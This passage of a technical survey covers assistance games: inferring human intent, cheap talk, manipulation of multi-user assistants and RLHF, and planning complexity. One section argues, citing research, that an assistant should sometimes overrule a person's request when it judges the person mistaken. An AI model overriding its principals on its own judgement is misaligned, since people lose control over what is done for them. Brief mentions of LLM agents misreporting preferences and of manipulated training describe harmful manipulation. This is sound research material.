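Keeping track of m gives the assistant another way to help. If the guest may be mistaken about parking, the assistant can say that only two hotels have it, and the guest can then change the request.

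People may also be unaware of some of their options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its packaging is flashy. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a hotel guest who has never heard the term "half board" may ask for "a hotel with breakfast", and an assistant that assumes they know the term will conclude that they don't want dinner.

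Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways in which the robot's list of the person's options could differ from the real one. In a typical case, the error did not change what the robot did. The effects of some errors cancelled out on average, because whenever a mismatch made the robot do worse, swapping the real list and the robot's list made it do better by the same amount. The worst results came when the person lacked the best option on the robot's list but had others that were missing from it. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one available, and the robot concludes the opposite of the truth. If a person does something that is not on the robot's list, the error is easy to detect, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default.

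No assistant will have a complete model of what people believe, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two results about this. The discouraging one is that when actions vary continuously, someone can always construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the assistant gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the points the assistant observes, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. The encouraging result is a bound on the expected error:

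E[ ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ̂ is the assistant's estimate and D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on preferences. A better human model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. The bound requires people to respond to their preferences in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to them. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, including mistaken beliefs about how the world works, though they tested the condition on people's actions rather than their words.

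If the model assigns zero probability to something people actually do, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A model of a perfectly careful speaker has this problem, because it assigns zero probability to a guest who wants parking saying only "hotel". A human model should therefore assign some probability to every message a person might plausibly send.

### When to follow the words and when to follow the aim

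People sometimes ask for things that work against their own aims even when they know the relevant facts. An assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational takes every request as proof that fulfilling it would serve the person. If the assistant instead uses a more realistic model, in which people sometimes choose badly and small mistakes are more common than large ones, it may conclude that not doing what the person said would serve them better.

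Suppose past trips have made an assistant 90% sure that a guest is better off with parking, but this time the guest asks for a hotel without it. If the guest never makes mistakes, the assistant can be certain that they are better off without parking. If they choose the wrong option 5% of the time, there is still a 32% chance that they would be better off with parking. At an error rate of 20%, the chance is 69%. An assistant that picks the more likely intent would therefore follow the request at the 5% error rate but overrule it at 20%.

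Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this choice in a repeated game in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks best, based on all the orders so far. If the robot's model is right, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the best one. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but it also takes longer to learn what the human wants, because each order is weaker evidence.

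The argument for disobedience is much weaker when the robot's model of the human is wrong. For example, a guest in a wheelchair might keep choosing expensive hotels far from the centre because they have step-free access. No preferences about price and distance would justify these choices, so an assistant that considers only those two features treats each choice as a mistake and overrules it. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. It is therefore safer for an assistant to consider too many possible reasons for a request than too few.

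Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to check its model. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it works out which preferences would make that order most probable, then which action it would have chosen given those preferences. That action should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something the human cares about, so the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

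The robot in this game cannot ask a question, but an assistant that uses language can. If the right booking is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking a question that settles the matter reduces the payoff by 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9. That is better than obeying the guest who errs 5% of the time (0.68) or overruling the one who errs 20% of the time (0.69). The assistant should obey without asking only if the guest's error rate is below about 1.2%. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the related point that a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals has reason to ask for confirmation because it takes human mistakes into account.

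Asking someone to confirm a request is useful only if the second answer is more reliable than the first. Asking "Are you sure?" may catch a slip of the tongue, but a guest who has misjudged the cost of parking will probably say yes. Asking "Street parking there costs £30 a night. Do you still want a hotel without parking?" gives the guest a reason to reconsider.

The assistant also needs to know what kinds of mistakes people make, as well as how often they make them. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 study of reward inference, gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes the person makes occasional random errors concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Across random decision problems and a driving simulation, people's mistakes did far more damage when the robot modeled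 them wrongly than when it modeled them correctly.

### Careful and careless speakers

Suppose the guest knows the facts, makes sensible choices and is heard correctly, but chooses at random among the phrases that are true. A guest who wants parking then says just "hotel" half the time, so hearing "hotel" should raise the probability of "no parking wanted" only to 2/3. An assistant that assumes α = 4 still raises it to 0.94. If the assistant asks only when this probability is below 0.9, it does not ask, and it is wrong one in every three times it hears "hotel", instead of the one in 18 it expects.

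The opposite error does less harm. With the same rewards as before, an assistant that expects random wording asks whenever it hears "hotel". If the guest is a careful speaker, most of those questions are unnecessary, but each lowers the payoff by only 0.1. The table shows the average payoff over all guests.

| Guest | Assistant expects random wording | Assistant expects careful wording |
|---|---|---|
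| Chooses at random | 0.925 | 0.750 |
| Speaks carefully (α = 4) | 0.947 | 0.971 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this ordering holds in every game with a shared reward. Let H₀ be a literal human, who ignores how the robot will interpret them, and R₀ the best response to that human. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does, and R₁ the best response to the pedagogic human. Then

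U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁),

where U is the payoff they share. The first and last inequalities hold because no robot can do better than the best response to the human it faces. The middle one holds by the definition of H₁. A pragmatic robot with a literal human is therefore never better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

This gives the literal robot the better worst case, but the choice between robots also depends on how many people are pedagogic and how serious each error is. In the hotel example, the assistant that expects careful wording does better on average only if more than 88% of guests speak carefully.

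Milli and Dragan then tested the idea on data from 60 people who moved through a grid towards a goal. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour could be safe or lose the participant points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. Robots then tried to infer from each route which colours were safe.

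As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The pragmatic robot had been more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. The literal assumption was more robust because real teachers deviated from the model.

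Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were not. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot was still no more accurate than the pragmatic one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified. The participants taught by showing routes through a grid, and teaching with words may come more naturally.

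A model that predicts human behaviour better can make the assistant's inferences worse. Milli and Dragan's proof of this can be restated with an example about hotels. Of nine guests, three want parking, and one of them says just "hotel". The other six don't want parking, and two of them say "hotel" while four say "hotel, no parking". Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B differs only in wrongly predicting that four of the six would say "hotel". If the assistant starts by considering both intents equally likely, then after hearing "hotel" it infers a 1/2 probability that the guest doesn't want parking under Model A, and 2/3 under Model B. Two of the three guests who said "hotel" didn't want parking, so the less accurate model leads to the better inference. This is an accident, because Model B's error offsets the assistant's mistaken starting assumption that half of all guests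 want parking. Designers should therefore test a human model by how well the assistant infers people's intents with it, as well as by how well it predicts what they say.

The pragmatic mushroom listeners that did worse than a literal listener had the same problem, because they assumed too long a horizon. Sumers and colleagues remedied this by having the listener infer the horizon together with the speaker's preferences.

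The hotel assistant can likewise estimate how careful the guest is. Suppose it initially considers the guest equally likely to be careful or careless. When the guest says "hotel", the assistant assigns "no parking wanted" a probability of 0.78, so it asks. If the guest replies that they do need parking, the probability that they are careless rises from 50% to 89%. If the same guest says "hotel" for a later trip on which they may or may not need parking, the assistant assigns "no parking wanted" a probability of only 0.69.

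This works only if the assistant's list of possible speakers includes someone like the real one. Inferring the horizon worked well on the mushroom advice that Sumers and colleagues collected from people. But Milli and Dragan had less success when they let their pragmatic robot treat people as a mixture of literal and pedagogic. The change made the robot's model fit the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately than before.

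## Humans who shape their messages to get a result

A speaker can depart from the truth and still be fully cooperative. The mushroom adviser exaggerates the value of spots to help the listener, and the pedagogic human teaches for the same reason. Neither would lose anything if the assistant learned the exact truth, because the human and the assistant want the same outcome.

A speaker can have a reason to shape a message when the assistant serves a reward that differs from the speaker's. Suppose an employee tells a company's travel assistant how much a trip will cost. The company wants the budget to match the cost, but the employee wants £50 more and so would prefer the assistant to overestimate the cost by £50. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share the same reward by definition, but many real assistants work for an employer, a family or a whole office as well as for the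 person typing.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and affect the outcome only through what the listener then does. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased speaker can convey in this way. In the standard example, the need θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employee sees θ and sends a message, and the assistant then sets a budget a. The losses are

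company: (a − θ)², employee: (a − θ − b)²,

where b is the employee's bias. If budgets run from £0 to £1,000, a bias of £50 means b = 1/20.

The assistant cannot rely on exact figures from an employee. If it believed them, an employee who needed £400 would ask for £450. If it expected this and deducted £50, the employee would ask for £500, and so on. Vague messages can remain credible because the employee could exaggerate only by asking for a much higher budget.

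| Message | True need | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | £0 to £133 | £67 |
| "Medium" | £133 to £467 | £300 |
| "High" | £467 to £1,000 | £733 |

An employee needs £120 but would like £170. Saying "low" would bring £103 less than the employee would like, and saying "medium" would bring £130 more. The employee truthfully says "low" because it brings the closer amount.

The boundaries have to fall where the employee is indifferent between two messages. As Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, derives, successive boundaries then satisfy

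θᵢ₊₁ = 2θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁ + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 1/20, three intervals have lengths x, x + 1/5 and x + 2/5. These add up to 1 when x = 2/15, which puts the boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 6/5, so three messages are the most that can work. Even two messages require 4b to be less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, nothing the employee says carries any information.

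The table shows the best case for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the company's average loss, converted to pounds.

| Employee's bias | Most messages that work | Typical error in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 7 | £57 |
| £50 | 3 | £126 |
| £100 | 2 | £176 |
| £250 or more | 1 | £289 |

The errors are larger than the bias unless the bias is very large, and they hurt the employee too. In this example, the employee's average loss is always the company's plus b², so before the employee learns what a trip needs, both would prefer more informative messages. But the employee gains from exaggerating once they know the need, which rules such messages out. Both may also do worse than the table shows, since it is always an equilibrium for the employee to send meaningless messages and the assistant to ignore them. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the original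 proof that these coarse equilibria exist.

The same model applies when the assistant is biased instead, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the honesty of language models.

### Why more words do not help

An employee who can use all of English can still convey no more than "low", "medium" or "high". Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a general argument that helps explain why. If every sentence the employee might use is replaced with the budget it leads to, neither player's incentives change, so the sentences matter only through the budgets. Jiang shows that any two of those budgets must be at least b apart, so there can be only a limited number of them. A long email about hotel prices in conference season therefore has the same effect as the word "medium" if both lead to a budget of £300.

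In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, the assistant was short of messages. Here the employee has plenty, but few that the assistant can believe.

Language can still help when the speaker compares options. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which product it is. Praising both is useless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an employee who wants £50 extra for each of two trips can be honest about which trip needs more. An assistant facing a biased speaker may therefore learn more by asking for comparisons than by asking for amounts.

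The bias also matters less when the possible needs are few and far apart. If every trip needs £0, £250, £500 or £750, an employee who wants £50 more than the trip needs will tell the truth, because the smallest exaggeration would get them £200 more than they want.

### One assistant for several people

Conflicts of interest arise naturally when an assistant serves a group. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to one robot and N humans, each with a private reward. The robot tries to maximise the sum of the rewards, but each human tries to maximise their own, which gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want.

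Suppose Ana and Ben share an office, and an assistant sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they ask for. Ana wants 20°C and Ben wants 24°C, so honest requests give 22°C. If Ben expects Ana to be honest, he can ask for 28°C and get 24°C. Ana can respond by asking for a lower temperature. If the assistant accepts requests from 10°C to 30°C, Ana ends up asking for 10°C and Ben for 30°C, and the room stays at 20°C. The range the assistant accepts now affects the result more than Ben's preferences do.

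Fickinger and colleagues found that robots that learn from demonstrations have the same weakness. In the method they studied, the robot's behaviour matches the average of everyone's demonstrations. A person can steer it by multiplying what they want by the number of people and subtracting what the others showed, just as Ben's request was 2 × 24 − 20. A computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

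Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, illustrates the danger of learning from people who shape their messages to get a result. It learned from the tweets people sent it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

A cleverer rule cannot remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved about voting. A rule is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. If people's preferences can take any form and the rule does not use chance, a straightforward rule must either let one person dictate the outcome or allow only two outcomes. Straightforward rules that use chance can do little better, because they must be lotteries over rules with similar defects. The theorem covers any rule that turns people's choices into outcomes, so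 it also applies when those choices are sentences in a free conversation.

Some restrictions on preferences remove the incentive to exaggerate. If everyone wants the temperature to be as close as possible to their own ideal, the assistant can use the middle request instead of the average. With three people who want 20°C, 22°C and 24°C, it chooses 22°C, and the person who wants 24°C gains nothing by asking for 40°C. But people ask assistants for many things that do not lie on a single scale.

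*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in the training of language models. In one standard method for combining the judgements of several raters, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one. But any method that makes honesty best for each of k raters can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward, so with ten raters, full protection against lying could mean losing 90% of that reward.

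Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences, take the median for each feature, and plan cautiously around the remaining uncertainty. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater provides more comparisons. This guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which it couldn't do if, for example, more detailed answers were always longer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits what a group can gain by misreporting, without eliminating it.

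### Voting by doing

Fickinger and colleagues propose making people act on their preferences instead of only announcing them. They call such an arrangement *collegial*. A person who demonstrates something they don't want has to live with it, so lying has a natural penalty. Person i chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(what the robot then does)],

where β is how much the person's own action matters compared with the robot's.

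For example, three colleagues ask an assistant to choose a caterer for a party. It picks the option with the most votes and breaks ties at random. Dana values Thai food at 0.5, Italian at 0.4 and Greek at 0.1. One of the other two votes for Italian and the other for Greek. Dana votes for Italian, which is worth 0.4 to her, because a vote for Thai would create a three-way tie worth only 1/3 on average.

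Now suppose the assistant ignores what people say and counts what they order for their own lunch. Suppose also that Dana cares as much about lunch as about the party (β = 1). Ordering Thai is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Dana and ordering Italian is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so Dana orders Thai. If Dana had valued Thai at 0.46 and Italian at 0.44, Dana would still have gained by misleading the assistant. Fickinger and colleagues show that in votes of this kind, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to mislead the assistant falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when people act instead of announcing their preferences.

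A large enough β removes the incentive to mislead the robot, whatever rule the robot uses. If rewards lie between 0 and M, and a person's best option beats the next best by at least γ, any β above M/γ is enough. The person can then gain at most M by misleading the robot, but loses more than M on their own action. With M = 1 and Dana's gap of 0.1, this condition is met if lunch matters more than ten times as much as the party.

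This requirement is the mechanism's main weakness. In a grid simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, a strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100, meaning that what people did themselves mattered about a hundred times as much as what the assistant did for them. An assistant has little to offer under those conditions. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version that gets a similar effect by having people act many times before the robot acts once, but this delays the help.

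Honest actions may also reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues describe a procedure in which people take turns and the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before. People then reveal their whole ranking, but not how strongly they prefer one option to another. In the worst case, the total this procedure achieves falls short of the best possible total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

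In the office-supplies game, the human could avoid a small sacrifice by sending free messages. When interests conflict, a signal is believable because the sender makes that kind of sacrifice.

### Evidence that people and models misreport

Some people give automated systems false information when they benefit from it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites studies in which a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions. Some claimed experience or devices they did not have so that they could get better-paid work.

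The speaker may also be an AI system acting for someone. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language-model agents submit ranked lists to procedures that paired them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which people can manipulate, agents that misreported their rankings got partners they preferred. Misreporting seldom helped under EADA, another manipulable procedure.

Neither study had users lie about their preferences in conversation with an assistant. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, which tests models that each serve several simulated users. Some users falsely claim to have permission to see confidential data such as salaries. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting such data fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protection, but only 60.4 for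 helping users who did have permission. A model that cannot tell true claims from false ones can leak less data only by refusing more users who have permission, and Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model. Because the tests gave the models explicit rules about whose requests come first, they do not show how well a model would weigh exaggerated preferences.

### What the remedies cost

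The travel example makes it possible to compare several remedies. The table gives average losses for a bias of £50, or b = 1/20.

| Arrangement | Company's loss | Employee's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Cheap talk with three messages | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Costly signals | 0 | 0.0525 |
| Assistant can check the need | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Assistant grants every request | 0.0025 | 0 |

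A costly signal works by making exaggeration unprofitable. For an employee who would otherwise get exactly what the trip needs, a slightly higher budget is worth 2b per unit. If each unit of budget also requires the employee to give up 2b, perhaps in time spent on paperwork, the employee gains nothing by asking for more than the trip needs. The assistant then learns θ exactly, but the employee loses 0.05 on average to paperwork. Their combined loss is 0.0525, which is worse than the 0.0343 under cheap talk.

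*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies speakers who deliberately waste money, which can let a biased speaker convey more. Payments avoid this waste because someone else receives the money, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses them to reward honest feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments also favour people for whom money matters less.

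Exaggeration is much easier to deal with when the assistant can check claims. If employees can show a hotel quote, those with the greatest needs will want to, so the assistant can infer that an employee who doesn't show one probably has a lower need. Employees with the next greatest needs then have a reason to show their quotes too. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) applies a related idea to AI summaries. Each source gets a score, and if its chance of inclusion rises linearly with that score, honest reporting is its best strategy. But no quote or second source can confirm how much someone dislikes a noisy room. Many claims fall somewhere in between, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable claims as two ends of a range, with lies that carry some penalty in the middle.

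When people can't prove a preference, an assistant can use their past behaviour as evidence instead. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people wrote instructions for an AI agent and also chose between gambles. The agent predicted their later choices better from their earlier choices than from their instructions. These people had no reason to lie, so the result shows only that behaviour can be more informative than words. Once people know that an assistant is learning from what they do, they may shape their actions too, as Fickinger and colleagues' demonstrators did.

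An assistant can also include the speaker's motives in its human model, treating b as another hidden quantity alongside θ. This protects it from being fooled but does not recover the information that the bias destroys. The computation can also be hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that even deciding whether the listener can do better than ignoring the speaker is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem is easier when the listener has only two actions or when the number of possible states is small and fixed. Wrongly assuming bias also does harm. If an assistant deducts £50 from an honest employee's requests, it underfunds every trip by £50.

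Granting requests works well for a single speaker with a small bias. The employee asks for £50 too much and gets it, so the company's error is £50 instead of the £126 that cheap talk produces. Cheap talk does worse because, as Wolitzky points out, the listener cannot commit to a rule in advance, whereas a company can fix an assistant's rule and publish it. The assistant will be able to work out that each trip needs £50 less than the employee requested, but it must not deduct the £50, because employees who expect a deduction will inflate their requests further and the assistant will no longer be able to tell what each trip needs. Granting requests is better than ignoring them as long as the bias is below about £289. This does not carry over to a group, where one person's exaggeration comes at another's expense, as it did for Ana and Ben.

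## How hard the game is to solve

Even when the human and the assistant want the same outcome, they have to find policies that work well together, and in the worst case no computer could find them in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends mainly on what each player knows that the other doesn't, and on how many messages they can choose from.

### Planning with private information

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) uses this theory to compare planning problems with a limited number of steps.

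| Who is planning | Complexity | Time for exact methods in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that sees part of the world | PSPACE-complete | Exponential |
| Two or more agents that see different parts | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe that the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

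Private information makes planning hard because a policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations a player might have. Suppose each player privately sees a 0 or a 1 at each of ten steps, then chooses once between two actions. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so each player has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for making that choice. The value of each rule also depends on which rule the other player follows.

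Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a puzzle about floor tiles. The game picks two squares on a huge grid, and each player sees only one of them and chooses a tile for it. The players lose a point if the squares are next to each other and the tiles don't fit together, or if they have the same square and choose different tiles. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree in advance on a tiling of the whole grid. The grid can have exponentially more squares than the game has states.

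An assistance game is easier to solve than a general team problem because the only private information is the human's intent θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact when they replaced the two players with a single coordinator. Their coordinator has to track only the world state and θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states, whereas in a general team problem it would have to track everything each player might have seen. This simplification does not apply when the assistant also has private information, as in the file-deletion game.

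At each step, the coordinator still has to choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| combinations of an action for the robot and a rule that specifies the human's action for every possible θ. If the human has 1,000 possible messages and six possible intents, there are 10¹⁸ such rules.

Designers often avoid this by fixing a model of the human, but the resulting assistance POMDP is still hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic.

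### A faster way to plan

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the human's rules. Their method works backwards from the end of the game. At each step it considers a possible plan σ for the robot, which consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a rule v that gives the robot's next plan for each thing the human might do. The human knows θ and sees the state, so once the plan is fixed, the method can calculate her best action directly:

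V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max_{aᴴ} Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

V_σ(s, θ) is the value of plan σ in state s for a human with intent θ. The maximum is taken over the human's actions separately for each θ, so the planner doesn't have to list every combination of actions across intents. Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

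One test used a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. In the version with two ingredients, each player can add either one or do nothing.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per step | Time, old method | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
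| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. When Malik and colleagues added a third ingredient, the new method took five seconds, while the old one hadn't finished after two hours. They also built the update into approximate planners, and one of the games they solved had about 10 billion states.

The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The maximum can be replaced by any model in which the probability of each action depends on its expected value, including the noisy choices that Fisac and colleagues assumed. But that expected value depends on how the robot will respond, so the human must be able to predict the robot. In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human took the robot's learning into account. When she ignored it, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was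 otherwise rational and about 40% if she wasn't.

The method removes the exponential dependence on the number of intents, but not on the number of things the human can do or say. If the robot and the human each have three actions, the robot has 81 possible two-step plans, because each plan needs a response to every human action. If the human instead has 1,000 possible messages, the robot has about 10⁴⁷⁷ plans, although the algorithm can discard many of them.

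Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning still too slow for a robot to do while it works. They identify a much easier class of games, in which both players can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. The human's next action then reveals the goal, and the rest is ordinary planning. The robot can find the match with a single round of the reasoning that let the pragmatic robot recognise the right shape in their block-building example. People who share a language with the assistant and can state their goal in a sentence can get the same benefit without this reasoning.

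### Choosing a code

So far, one planner has computed both policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study two players who learn separately and start without a common language. The players repeat a short game for T rounds:

1. The human sees the current preference θₜ, which is one of N possibilities, and takes one of Mᴴ actions.
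2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with one of Mᴿ actions of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees how large it is.

The preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the players' total reward with a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence:

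Regret(T) = α · max_{πᴴ, πᴿ} Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ.

If regret grows more slowly than T, any shortfall between the players' average reward and that share shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Finding the best pair by trying them all is hopeless, because there are Mᴴ^N · Mᴿ^Mᴴ pairs. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, that is 10²⁰. The problem gets simpler once the assistant's policy is fixed, because the human should then just choose whichever action leads to the highest reward. It is therefore enough to search over the assistant's policies. Each is a set S of message–response pairs, with one response per message, and its value to a human with preference θ is

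V_θ(S) = max_{(aᴴ, aᴿ) ∈ S} r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

This function has diminishing returns, meaning that a new pair adds less value when the set already contains other useful pairs.

Suppose a help desk has three guides and each caller has one of six equally likely problems. Guide A solves problems 1, 2, 3 and 4. Guide B solves 1, 2 and 5, and guide C solves 3, 4 and 6. A caller can press one of two unlabelled buttons, and the assistant sends a guide in response.

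| Guides assigned to the two buttons | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

A greedy method starts with the most useful guide, A, which solves four problems, and then adds whichever guide helps most. B and C each solve three problems on their own but add only one to A's four, so the greedy code solves five. The best code uses B and C and solves all six. With a third button, every guide could have its own, so there would be no need to choose.

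Anyone can check three combinations by hand, but with 100 guides and 20 buttons there are about 5 × 10²⁰. The greedy method is always guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If there are k buttons, adding all k guides in the best code would close the whole gap between the current code and the best one. At least one of those guides must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best code's value, which is a quarter with two buttons and never more than 1/e, or about 37%, with any number of buttons.

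This argument works only if the buttons don't affect the reward. When the human's actions also earn reward, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get the same share in a different way. They let the assistant's policy be a mixture of message–response pairs, so that they can use standard methods for smooth optimisation, and then randomly round the mixture to an actual policy.

### What separate learners can achieve

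The players also have to find compatible policies without a planner directing them both. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, based on the preferences seen so far, and follows the human's half of the plan. The algorithm rarely changes the plan. The assistant learns by trial and error which response works best for each human action, and adapts after each change.

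Over T rounds, the human and the AI together earn at least a 1 − 1/e share of what the best pair would have earned, minus regret that grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round shrinks so slowly that reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

A shared code improves the rate to √T, so the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. Before the game, the players agree on a random string of human actions and on a way to spell out any policy for the assistant. When the plan changes, the human plays the string to signal that a new policy follows, then spells it out. With ten human actions, ten responses and a million rounds, each announcement takes 22 rounds. Even this small shared language saves the assistant from relearning its policy by trial and error. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

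These guarantees are weak for games of realistic length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for ten human actions and ten responses is not useful until about 600 million rounds without the shared code, or 100,000 with it. The algorithms may do much better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. That would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses games like the help desk, where the human's action serves only as a message. Choosing the best guides for a limited number of buttons is an example of the *maximum coverage problem*, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that even approximating it closely is hard. In general, unless P = NP, no efficient method can distinguish a help desk where some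 code serves every caller from one where every code fails more than a third of them. Choosing what a few messages should mean can therefore be hard even when the actions that carry them don't also have to earn reward.

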